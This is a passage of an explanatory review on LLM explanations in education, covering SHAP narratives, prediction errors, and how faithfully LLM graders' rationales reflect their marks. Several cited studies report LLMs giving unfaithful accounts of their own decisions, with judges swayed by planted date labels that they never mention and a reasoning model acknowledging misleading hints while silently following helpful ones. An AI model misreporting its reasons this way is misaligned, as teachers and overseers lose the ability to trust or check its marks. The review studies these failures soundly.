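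In 86% of direction errors across the study's four datasets, which also covered law-school admission, credit and employment, the LLM presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a "plausible falsehood", because it sounds reasonable but contradicts SHAP.

The school data contain a good test of this tendency. For a third of the flagged students, all three top factors pointed towards passing. The two Mistral models justified the flags by presenting some of these strengths as risks, for example by mentioning past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. Many of these flags probably resulted from the low threshold, a predicted risk of only 10%. The prompt included both the student's risk and the threshold, so the LLMs could have explained that the main factors looked good but the school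 was being very cautious.

Software can catch many errors of this kind. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with explanations from an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four runs. Of the 20 explanations about students, 8 contained at least one error. One of those 8 gave the wrong figure for how often a student went out, counted weekend drinking in the student's favour when its SHAP value counted against the student, and put two factors in the wrong order.

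In the simplest version of He and Martens's method, an LLM extracts the value, direction and rank of each factor from the explanation. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table, and the LLM rewrites the explanation if any are wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the LLM, the number of faulty explanations about students fell from 8 to 1, and across all five datasets it fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. When the researchers added another LLM to make the text flow better, accuracy on rank dropped in four of the five datasets.

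The check covers only values, directions and ranks, so a claim like "Ben has lost motivation" could pass. In one explanation in the paper, the LLM wrote that a student's five past failures reduce the chance of passing because they indicate "low educational engagement". The SHAP table supports the claim that the failures reduce the chance, but the LLM added the reason itself, and the student may have worked hard and failed anyway.

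Some errors are easier to prevent. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT occasionally confused the average prediction with the individual's prediction when reading SHAP plots, so they added definitions of the symbols to the prompt. With this mistake, it could have told Ben that his risk was 20% instead of 62%. In the Portuguese test, the prompt gave the probability as a number, and all five LLMs stated it correctly for every student.

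### How errors accumulate

The prediction itself is often the weakest part. In iLLuMinaTE, the model for the geomatics course had a balanced accuracy of 76.8%, the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed. In a class with 100 of each, about 46 of the 200 would receive a fluent explanation of a wrong prediction. The final test used only a tenth of the course's 452 students, so the true balanced accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

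The African cities model was more accurate, at 80.3%, but only 9.9% of the students on that course passed. If the model was equally accurate for students who passed and students who failed, then out of 1,000 students it would correctly predict a pass for about 80 and wrongly predict one for about 177. More than two-thirds of the students predicted to pass would therefore fail. An LLM could write each of them a warm explanation that faithfully described the model's reasons for predicting a pass, even though the prediction was wrong.

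The next source of error is the explainer. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested whether SHAP and LIME correctly ranked the features a model was most sensitive to. Both failed in 6% of cases on housing data. On wine data, where eleven chemical measurements are correlated with one another, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%.

These exact rates may not apply to students, but click data contain many correlated features. Total clicks, weekday clicks and video clicks all rise when someone studies more. In the example with the 99.74% prediction, CEM's ten most important features included two with the same description and value, ranked fifth and sixth with slightly different scores. An LLM could present them as separate findings.

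Then the LLM selects a few causes and puts them into words. Suppose the prediction is right for 154 students in the class of 200. If the explainer is right for 80% of those, as LIME was on the wine data, 123 are left. If the LLM gets the directions right for 95% of those, which is roughly what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, about 117 students get a correct prediction with correct reasons. That is fewer than six in ten, even if the LLM selects the causes perfectly. The rates come from different studies and the errors may overlap, so the total is only a rough guide. A school that tested only the LLM's wording would miss most of the errors, because they come from the prediction and the explainer.

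A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can be useful. If a tutor sees that the model predicts Amira will fail because she rarely logs in, and knows that she downloads everything and works offline, the tutor can ignore the warning. The tutor needs to see both the prediction and the reasons for it to do this. The last prompt in iLLuMinaTE instructs the LLM to leave the prediction out, which may be kind to students but also makes it harder for them to notice when the prediction is wrong.

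### Predicting failure and causing it

Few logins may predict failure because students who rarely log in learn less. But illness may cause both the missing logins and the fail, as it might for Ben. Or a student may have decided in week 2 to drop the course, which would also lead to both. A prediction model works equally well in all three cases, and SHAP would give logins a large value in each, but advice to log in more would help only in the first.

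LLMs make this confusion more likely because people want them to supply causes. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe an explanatory narrative as one that connects features and decisions through cause and effect, and present this as an advance on text that only restates the numbers. Such narratives are more readable, but SHAP values don't measure cause and effect outside the model, so the LLM has to supply the causes itself, usually from what generally sounds true about students.

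A more careful explanation describes only what the model did, as in "The model raised your risk because you logged in only twice," which someone can test. "You are at risk because you logged in only twice" is a claim about the student's life. To support it, the school would need something like a trial in which it encouraged a random half of the students to log in more and then compared the exam results. Raising the number of logins in a student's record and rerunning the model, as the simulation in iLLuMinaTE did with the actions students chose, shows only that the predicted outcome improves.

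Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, though less obviously. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) developed *KTCF* for knowledge tracing, in which a model uses a student's past answers to predict whether they will get the next question right. In their invented scenario, a model gives a student a 34% chance of correctly answering a question on decimal division. KTCF searches for earlier wrong answers that, had they been right, would have raised the prediction above 50%. It is designed to change as few answers as possible and to stay close to the target topic on a map of how topics are related. It never changes a right answer to a wrong one, whereas two older methods did so dozens of times per student.

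Kim and colleagues tested KTCF on 200 students who had got more than 45% of their mathematics questions wrong. The best version flipped the prediction for 93% of them, compared with 72.5% and 88% for the two older methods. It changed an average of 50 answers per student, about a quarter of each student's history. Both older methods changed more, but 50 is still a lot of mistakes for a student to correct.

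A second procedure turns the changed answers into a study plan. For a student who had trouble telling leap years from ordinary years, it picked odd and even numbers, remainders, calendar cycles and counting multiples. A teacher might well choose the same topics. The older methods added less obviously useful ones, such as tree maps and magic squares.

The paper calls counterfactual explanations "inherently causal". That is true of the model, since changing those inputs changes its output. But the student can't change 50 old answers. She can practise remainders now, though the experiment didn't address whether this would improve her grasp of leap years. Kim and colleagues plan a user study to find out, and suggest that LLMs could write the instructions.

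### When explainers disagree

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a doctoral thesis (Swamy, 2025), compared five explainers on the same students and models and found that they systematically disagreed. Expert educators couldn't resolve this disagreement because they differed on which explanations to trust.

The iLLuMinaTE appendix shows how this could affect a student. For what appears to be the same student, with a 74.54% predicted chance of passing, CEM ranks the number of sessions and the regularity of study hours highest. LIME's top features are mostly about problems and quizzes, such as how many problems the student passed and how many attempts the quizzes took. An LLM given the CEM results would probably advise the student to log in more often and keep regular hours, while one given the LIME results would probably advise more practice on problems.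 The student would see only one of these texts, and either would be worded confidently.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because LIME estimates how strongly each feature pushed the prediction, while CEM looks for changes that would reverse it. Their answers can differ and both be right, so an explanation should at least make clear which of the two it is reporting. Disagreement between two methods that estimate the same thing is more worrying, because at least one of them must be wrong about the model. A cautious system could run several explainers and let the LLM mention only the factors they agree on, although explainers with the same weakness could make the same mistake.

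Swamy's thesis argues for the more thorough solution of using models that are interpretable by design. If the model is simple enough to read, nobody has to estimate what it did, and the LLM can work from the actual calculation. This seems the better choice for consequential decisions if the loss of accuracy is small. Even then, a factor that predicts an outcome may not cause it, and the LLM could still misread the numbers.

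### Recommendations without a breakdown

Some systems leave out the explainer. Li, Lyu and colleagues, in *Improving Course Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI*, used a neural network trained on the records of 2,795 engineering students to recommend university courses. They then gave an LLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the recommended courses, their descriptions and the student's grades, and had it explain why each course was suitable. They did not tell the LLM which inputs had led the network to recommend the course.

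The team used four prompts to generate 120 explanations, covering five courses for each of six students, and three instructors rated them all. On a six-point scale, explanations from the most basic prompt averaged between 2.8 and 4.2 on the four criteria. Those from the best prompt averaged between 5.0 and 5.4. That prompt added structured reasoning, a theory of what makes an explanation relevant, and descriptions of what each course covers. Agreement among the instructors ranged from 0.22 for clarity to 0.59 for specificity, where 1 would be perfect, so the exact averages aren't very reliable, but all three instructors rated the later prompts above the earlier ones.

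These ratings measure how good a case the LLM made for the course. The LLM explained one recommendation, for an advanced communication course, by saying that the student got 80 in the introductory one. That is a good reason to take the course. But the network also uses the semester, so it may have recommended the course mainly because engineering students usually take it then, and the explanation would read the same.

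A simple experiment would show how much the explanations depend on the recommendations. Researchers could mix in some courses that the network had ranked near the bottom for a student and ask the LLM to explain why they were recommended. If instructors found these as convincing as the explanations for the real recommendations, the explanations would be of little use to a student deciding whether to trust the system. The would-be engineer whom the system steered towards easier mathematics, for example, would have got an equally convincing argument for the harder course.

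## When an LLM explains its own mark, does it say how the mark was reached?

An LLM's mark doesn't come with SHAP values, so checking its rationale means changing the work and seeing whether the mark changes as the rationale implies. Amira's teacher did this with the spelling. Researchers who have tried more systematic versions mostly find that an LLM's stated reasons carry some information about how it reached a decision, but too little to rely on a single rationale.

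### Reasons before or after the mark

An LLM generates text in small pieces, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If a prompt asks for the mark first, the LLM generates the mark before the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced it. The two may still have a common cause. For example, a comparison missing from the student's work could both lower the mark and lead to a comment about it in the rationale.

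Some prompts require the LLM to give its reasons before the score. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) includes one for scoring narrative essays from 0 to 4. The LLM works through the essay's clarity, development, organisation and language, then records the evidence it observed, the reasoning that connects this evidence to a score, and finally the score.

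If an LLM gives its reasons before the mark, they can influence the mark, because the LLM generates it with those reasons already in the text, but they may not. A weak opening paragraph in the student's work may already have made a 2 by far the most likely mark, and the LLM may then list the kind of evidence that usually goes with a 2.

### The deletion test

The deletion test is a simple way to check whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its mark. Researchers remove the passages cited in the explanation, have the model score what is left, and measure the change in score. Suppose a model rates a lesson 5 for feedback and attributes the rating to the teacher asking a pupil to justify her answer. If the rating is still 5 without that exchange, the explanation looks doubtful.

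The test can fail a good explanation. If the teacher asks for justifications six times, five may be enough for a mark of 5, so deleting one would not change the mark. Deletion also produces odd transcripts, in which a pupil answers a question that has been removed.

Bueno and colleagues ran this test on their lesson transcripts, which experts had rated from 1 to 7. They used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing. They fine-tuned eight older language models, such as BERT, on the expert ratings and used SHAP to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the rating. They compared these models with nine LLMs, which they prompted with one example for each rating. They then gave each LLM the transcript and a rating and asked it for the ten most influential sentences.

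They deleted the ten sentences one at a time, rescoring after each deletion, and reported the average change:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[f(x_{i-1})-f(x_i)\big]=\frac{f(x_0)-f(x_{10})}{10}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the transcript after *i* deletions and *f* is the model's rating. The intermediate ratings cancel out, so the reported average is a tenth of the total change. The largest average, 0.0388 for the LLM Qwen3 235B, therefore means that the ratings fell by about 0.39 points after ten deletions. The table gives the totals for the six models that the researchers also tested with random deletions.

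| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Fall after ten chosen deletions | Fall after ten random deletions | Spread of the model's ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | the LLM itself | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the LLM itself | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
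| Mistral Small | the LLM itself | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The LLMs' choices were better than random, though for Mistral Small the difference is tiny.

### Is SHAP really more faithful?

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than LLM rationales. SHAP does come out ahead when changes in the ratings are compared with how much each scorer's ratings vary. Across all 17 scorers, deleting the sentences SHAP selected moved the ratings by 24% to 108% of their standard deviation, while deleting the sentences the LLMs selected moved them by 4% to 34%. The unscaled falls alone don't support the conclusion, because the biggest came from an LLM's own selection. But the fine-tuned models hardly varied their ratings, so a fall of 0.33 is large for BERT, while a fall of 0.39 is modest for Qwen.

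The averages may also hide accurate explanations, because the formula keeps the sign of each change. If deleting the key sentences lowers a good lesson's rating by half a point and raises a bad lesson's by half a point, the average change is zero, even though both explanations cited the right sentences.

The researchers also deleted sentences selected for one model from another model's input. Deleting the sentences SHAP selected for the fine-tuned models lowered Qwen's ratings by 1.28 to 1.44 points, more than three times the effect of deleting Qwen's own selection. Taken at face value, this means that analysing a different model identified the sentences that affected Qwen's ratings better than Qwen's own explanation did. However, the other two LLMs didn't show the same pattern. Llama's ratings rose by 0.57 points when one set of SHAP sentences was deleted and fell by 0.13 and 0.10 with the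 others, less than the 0.17-point fall from deleting its own selection. Strangely, deleting a single sentence often caused most of the shift, and deleting the next nine changed little more.

A more basic problem is that the prompt attributed the rating to an expert, when it actually came from a model, and asked which sentences had most strongly influenced the rating. The LLM therefore had to infer an expert's reasons in a separate request, and could have done so well without identifying anything about its own scoring. It also returned only sentence numbers. A written rationale could have mentioned something that no ten sentences capture, such as the absence of any follow-up questions.

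The scorers were also inaccurate. Giving every lesson the same middling rating would produce an average error of 0.96 points. The best fine-tuned model had the same average error, and the LLMs' errors ranged from 1.02 to 1.98. So SHAP was explaining models that had learned very little about good feedback, and the sentences it picked look odd as a result. A random sample of them includes "635." and "1, 2, 3.", while the LLMs' picks include "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side."

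A teacher would find the polygon sentence far more convincing than "635." as a reason for a rating. But if "635." affected the rating, the teacher should be told, because it would be strong grounds for a complaint.

SHAP and the LLM rarely chose the same sentences. Their mean overlap was 0.085 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sentences on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with that overlap would share one or two sentences. SHAP was explaining one model's rating, while the LLM was explaining what it took to be an expert's rating, so the low overlap isn't evidence against either method.

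The study is good evidence that asking an LLM which sentences influenced its ratings is an unreliable way to find out what drives them. It does not show how well an LLM's written rationale would explain a rating if the prompt made clear that the rating was the LLM's own.

### A study that found LLM explanations faithful

In *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion, calling the explanations they examined faithful. The explanations came from a small Mistral model, the best of three LLMs that rated short reflections from 1 (vague) to 4 (specific). Students had written the reflections after science and engineering lectures.

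An explanation counted as "faithful" if it didn't contradict the student's reflection. Another language model compared the two texts and found contradictions in only 5.48% of cases. This is a lenient test of factual accuracy. One student wrote about not knowing which equations went into which sections of "the WDM", and Mistral's explanation expanded this to "Worked Distributed Model". If Mistral made that up, the test could easily miss it, because it contradicts nothing the student wrote.

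Elaraby and Litman's second test, of what they call fidelity, comes closer to examining how the model reached the score. They took 400 explanations for which Mistral's score had matched the human score. They had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation to justify a different score, then told Mistral to score the reflection using the rewritten explanation. In 93% of cases, Mistral's new score no longer matched the human score.

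The test shows that an LLM will follow an explanation supplied by someone else, but not that the LLM's own explanation had determined its original score. In the published example, the rewritten explanation ends by stating that the reflection deserves a 4, so Mistral only had to copy the number. A harder version of the test would change the evidence in the explanation without mentioning any score.

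The result suggests a risk in asking for reasons first, since a bad rationale could make the score less accurate. Elaraby and Litman think this may be why explanations didn't improve Mistral's marking. Without examples in the prompt, its agreement with human raters (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.595 to 0.556 when it had to explain first. A small fine-tuned model that gave no explanations reached 0.658.

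### Are the criteria separate inside the model?

A rationale like "good vocabulary, weak grammar" implies that the model treats vocabulary and grammar separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) looked for this separation inside 25 small language models as they scored 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English.

The researchers started with 26 good responses and had an LLM damage each one on a single criterion at a time, for example by adding grammar mistakes while leaving the spelling alone. Two trained raters checked every damaged version and always identified the damaged criterion. The researchers then compared a model's internal activity on the original and damaged versions, and used the average difference as a "direction" for each criterion. For five of the six criteria, adding that direction to the model's activity while it scored an essay raised the score.

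In the two longer writing tasks, the models represented the criteria fairly distinctly. But when an essay had damaged grammar, strengthening the model's representation of grammar helped the score barely more than strengthening its representation of another criterion. Across all the comparisons, strengthening the matching criterion had an advantage of 0.0074 score points, or 1.74% of its effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria seem to affect the score through one shared control in the models.

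This comparison can't establish that on its own. A marker who judged every criterion separately and added up the results would also show no matching advantage, because improving the vocabulary of an essay with bad grammar would raise its total just as improving the grammar would.

A follow-up check is more convincing. When the researchers removed the part that all the criteria's directions had in common, what remained changed the score about as much as a random push did. We would expect this if the shared part caused nearly all of the directions' effect on the score.

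If marking products behave this way, a rationale that attributes a low mark to grammar may be describing a general impression of quality in the language of the rubric. But it's far from certain that they do. None of the 25 models was trained to follow instructions, the largest had about 10 billion parameters, and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones, with a median correlation of 0.41. The study also didn't collect any rationales. Human markers also let a general impression influence their marks for separate criteria, so the models could have learned to do this from people.

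### Planting a cause

Researchers can plant an influence on a decision instead of guessing what influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They attached made-up labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again.

With creative writing, swapping the two texts' dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 16 percentage points. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its reasons. With factual answers, Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but the dates still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points. So a model can mention an irrelevant factor in its reasons and still be influenced by it.

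These models are fairly old, and they had to give their choice before their reason. Still, a school that searched its LLM's rationales for signs of an improper influence could find none even when one had affected the marks.

Reasons can also change while the decision stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small LLMs pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, and labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as written by older software. Even when a misleading label didn't change the verdict, the explanation changed a lot. The reported difference was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but unrelated texts would score around 0.5 under the paper's own formula, so these figures are hard to reconcile with that formula. They may be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The changes favoured the label quite often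 for Mistral and Llama, but rarely for the other three models.

The researchers propose that the LLM first write notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and then score from those notes alone, without changing them. They tested this by showing each LLM the wrong labels, then correcting them. When the LLMs gave a direct verdict, they changed it in 76% to 85% of cases after the correction, although the summaries had not changed. When they scored from fixed notes, they changed it in only 5% to 22% of cases.

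Merely telling the LLM to consider each criterion didn't help, and 76% to 82% still changed. The instruction made things worse when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. A rubric apparently gives an LLM more ways to justify a preference for length, such as calling the padded version more complete.

The remedy worked partly because the LLMs declared ties for 82% to 94% of the pairs when they hadn't seen any labels. Ties were sensible for summaries with the same content, but a marker who must choose between 11 and 12 can't declare one. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and nobody seems to have tried the method on student essays yet, though doing so would take little effort.

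### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models generate a long trace of their working before they answer. This trace seems like the ideal rationale for a mark because it comes first and may include considerations that a summary leaves out.

A reasoning trace can also leave things out. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If marking worked the same way, the model might object in its trace to a misleading note from an earlier marker but follow a correct one without mentioning it. An auditor who tested the system only with misleading notes would then greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges notes.

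It's also unclear how much of a long trace affects the mark. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had LLMs grade exam answers with different amounts of reasoning. Raising the graders' reasoning effort changed the marks by at most 0.006 of full marks, or about a tenth of a mark on a 20-mark question, which suggests that most of the extra reasoning didn't affect the result. But these graders had a rubric containing the official answer. Without that answer, the amount of reasoning did matter. Amira's essay has no official answer, so her teacher might learn more from a trace than someone marking a short factual question would.

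Many tests with hints are also becoming less useful, because they only work on models that fall for the hints, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that models now do so less often. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

### Using an explanation to predict the next decision

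*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a test that should keep working as models improve. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The rationale for Amira's 12 would lead a reader to predict that adding a comparison of causes would raise her mark and that correcting her spelling wouldn't, but both predictions would be wrong.

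The researchers gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other LLMs then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

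NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, they provide 6 of a possible 30 points, so the gain is 20%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with gains between 11% and 37%.

Using the models' reasoning traces instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion, and more reasoning effort helped little. These are the most recent reasoning models in any of the studies here, though newer ones have already replaced them. So there is no good reason yet to assume that a school can solve the problem by buying a model that reasons for longer.

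Only part of the gain comes from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced some explanations with ones by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost even less. A different model that could see only the question and the answer could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. An LLM does seem to know a little about its own decisions that others can't work out.

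The gain also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Nobody has measured it for essay marking, and we can't predict what it would be. Some of the shortfall may come from the models' inconsistency rather than their explanations, because a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be fully predictable. But inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that the researchers checked.

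The bigger worry is that the predictors in this study were LLMs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

With the explanation, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations made them much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. The gain in accuracy was about 5% by the NSG formula. The LLMs that did the same kind of task improved by 15 to 30 percentage points, although this may be partly because they guessed more often once they had an explanation.

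Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but was little use when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes an explanation misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a plausible detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

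The study had nothing to do with education and used GPT-4, an old model. Its two-point gain came from only 28 people and could be chance. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it is the wrong effect to have on a teacher who is supposed to check an LLM's marks.

### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale deserves credit as a rationale, but not as an account of how a decision was reached. It can still communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis. It seems sensible to treat an LLM's comments on a mark the same way.

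The most useful part of a rationale is usually a claim about the work. "The essay does not weigh the causes against each other" is true or false regardless of how the LLM reached the mark, and Amira's teacher can check it by reading the essay. If it's true and the mark scheme rewards comparison, the teacher can adopt it as their own reason for the mark and defend it to Amira or a senior examiner. If it's false, the teacher should mark the essay again.

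Confirming that an essay makes no comparison doesn't fully check its mark, because such an essay might deserve 12 or 14. A prompt can help by asking the LLM to justify one mark over another. The prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* requires the LLM to explain, when an essay is close to a boundary, why the neighbouring score fits less well. A teacher can dispute that explanation much more easily than a general comment about quality.

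A rationale can also be tested as a hypothesis about how the system marks. Amira's teacher did this with a single essay. An exam body could do it with several hundred and learn how often the stated reason affects the mark.

Exam providers can also build the marking system so that part of the explanation has to be faithful. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into components and lets each LLM-derived rating affect the total only through its own component. The provider can then calculate exactly how much a low grammar rating reduced a candidate's total. It still has to find out what lowered the grammar rating, which could be the spelling.

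## How often are marks and explanations wrong or biased, and whom does it affect?

Researchers can count how often marks and comments are wrong, even when nobody can tell what caused a mark. An LLM may make a false statement about a student's answer, or interpret the answer correctly but misapply the mark scheme. It may give the same essay a different mark on a second run, or change the mark depending on who seems to have written it. Most studies of these faults look at either marks or comments, so good results for one are little evidence that the other is reliable.

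### False statements

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. GPT-4 had the question, the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, but about 7% of its 2,389 comments still contained an error. Each of the 70 students received about 34 comments, of which two or three on average contained an error.

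The 7% includes more than false statements about students' work. Herklotz and colleagues flagged anything that might mislead a first-term student, from small technical slips to muddled explanations. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes feedback that misreads the student's submission or the assignment from feedback that contradicts itself or gets the subject wrong. Misreadings matter most to a student who disputes a mark, and they may be much rarer than 7%. The 7% could also be too low, because one researcher read all the comments and a second checked only those the first had flagged. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

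One question in the exam asked which of the mean, median, variance and mode are measures of central tendency. Suppose a student wrongly includes the variance and reads in the feedback that her whole answer is correct. She has no reason to check it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research that students find this kind of error harder to detect than others. She might well have complained if a correct answer had been marked wrong. Complaints will therefore miss many errors that favour students, much as the Texas rescores did.

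### Misapplied mark schemes

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers that an older LLM had written to school and textbook physics questions. Providing the official solutions made the marks more accurate, but providing false solutions made them less accurate. The LLMs relied on the solution they received, even though modern models can often work out the physics themselves.

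Suppose an answer key misprints 12 newtons as 21. A student who answers 12 loses the mark, and the LLM explains that her answer doesn't match the expected value. The explanation is probably faithful, and it matches the key, but the mark is wrong.

LLMs can also fail to follow a correct mark scheme. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while trying to keep the content the same. Two LLMs from 2024 then marked every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English. The table shows how many marks the essays lost anyway.

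| Rewritten version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In the invented example, Amira lost 3 marks out of 20 for spelling. Llama's penalty for grammar errors would take 1.2 marks off her score. Programming answers lost almost no marks, and in mathematics the only statistically significant loss was the 0.4 marks Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing.

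Rewriting an essay without changing its content is much harder than rewriting "x = 4", so some of the informal essays may really have made vaguer arguments. Jadhav and colleagues also gave human marks to each question rather than to each version, so the study can't show whether teachers would have followed the instruction to ignore style better than the LLMs did. Still, a school shouldn't assume that an LLM will ignore style when told to. The LLMs briefly justified each mark, but the study measured bias only in the marks.

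### The same essay, marked again

Recent models can mark very consistently. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a research project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, includes a test in which three LLMs re-marked 100 psychology essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero.

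People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't do that. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary web version of ChatGPT to mark 15 bioscience essays five times each. Marks out of 100 on a single criterion, such as organisation, typically varied by about 5 either way. The overall marks were steadier, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

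Newer models also give the same text different marks. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three of them rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, 152 times for each version of each document, at the default temperature. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 95% of the marks fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above the average for that version. A document that averages 6.0 could therefore get 5.5 or 6.7 on a single attempt.

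The software around the model made a bigger difference. When Popov sent Claude Sonnet 5.5 a short economics answer through a service called OpenRouter, the average mark was 3.56 out of ten. The average was 5.57 when another Claude model passed the same text to it, and 4.77 when that model passed it a file. This was an exploratory test with one model and one document, but a gap of two marks is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

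None of these three studies measured how often the reasons changed between runs. An LLM could give an essay 62 every time but recommend better evidence in one run and a clearer structure in another.

### Three frontier models and the examiners

Consistent marks can still be wrong. For the main part of the OpRaise project, 125 students at three UK universities contributed 761 psychology essays with their official coursework and exam marks. The researchers combined the marks of the three LLMs, giving more weight to the more accurate models, and compared the result with the official marks. In the table, "same class" means both marks fell in the same degree class, such as a First or an upper second. A rank agreement of 1 would mean that the AI and the examiners put the essays in the same order.

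| University | Essays | Same class | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Across all 761 essays, the AI and the examiners chose the same class about 44% of the time. The figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompts and then included those essays in the final results. Examiners also disagree with each other about essays. OpRaise considers the agreement at Cambridge close to what it would expect between two human markers, but not the agreement at the other two universities.

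The LLMs agreed with one another much more than with the examiners. At least two of the three chose the same class for over 99% of essays, although all three agreed on only 56%. If a university used a second LLM to check the first, both could make the same error, and the university could easily take their agreement as confirmation.

All the LLMs pulled marks towards the middle. On average, each gave several marks fewer than a human to an essay the human had marked at 75, and several more to one marked at 50. In the announcement of the report, Talmi warned that heavy use of AI would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance" (University of Cambridge, 2026). AI and human marks matched best on average from the upper 50s to the low 60s, which includes the boundary between a lower and an upper second. OpRaise's claim that the AI is least accurate at the boundaries that matter most is therefore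 true of the boundary for a First, but not of this one.

The LLMs also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or connected their ideas more explicitly. The effects were small, but these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Range of words was the strongest predictor of the LLMs' combined mark. The researchers didn't alter any essays, so this is only a correlation, but if the longer essays had simply been better, the examiners should have given them higher marks too. This result is consistent with the earlier finding in *Measuring What Matters* that padding essays with meaningless text didn't raise a scoring system's marks, because fluent extra paragraphs are harder to dismiss than gibberish.

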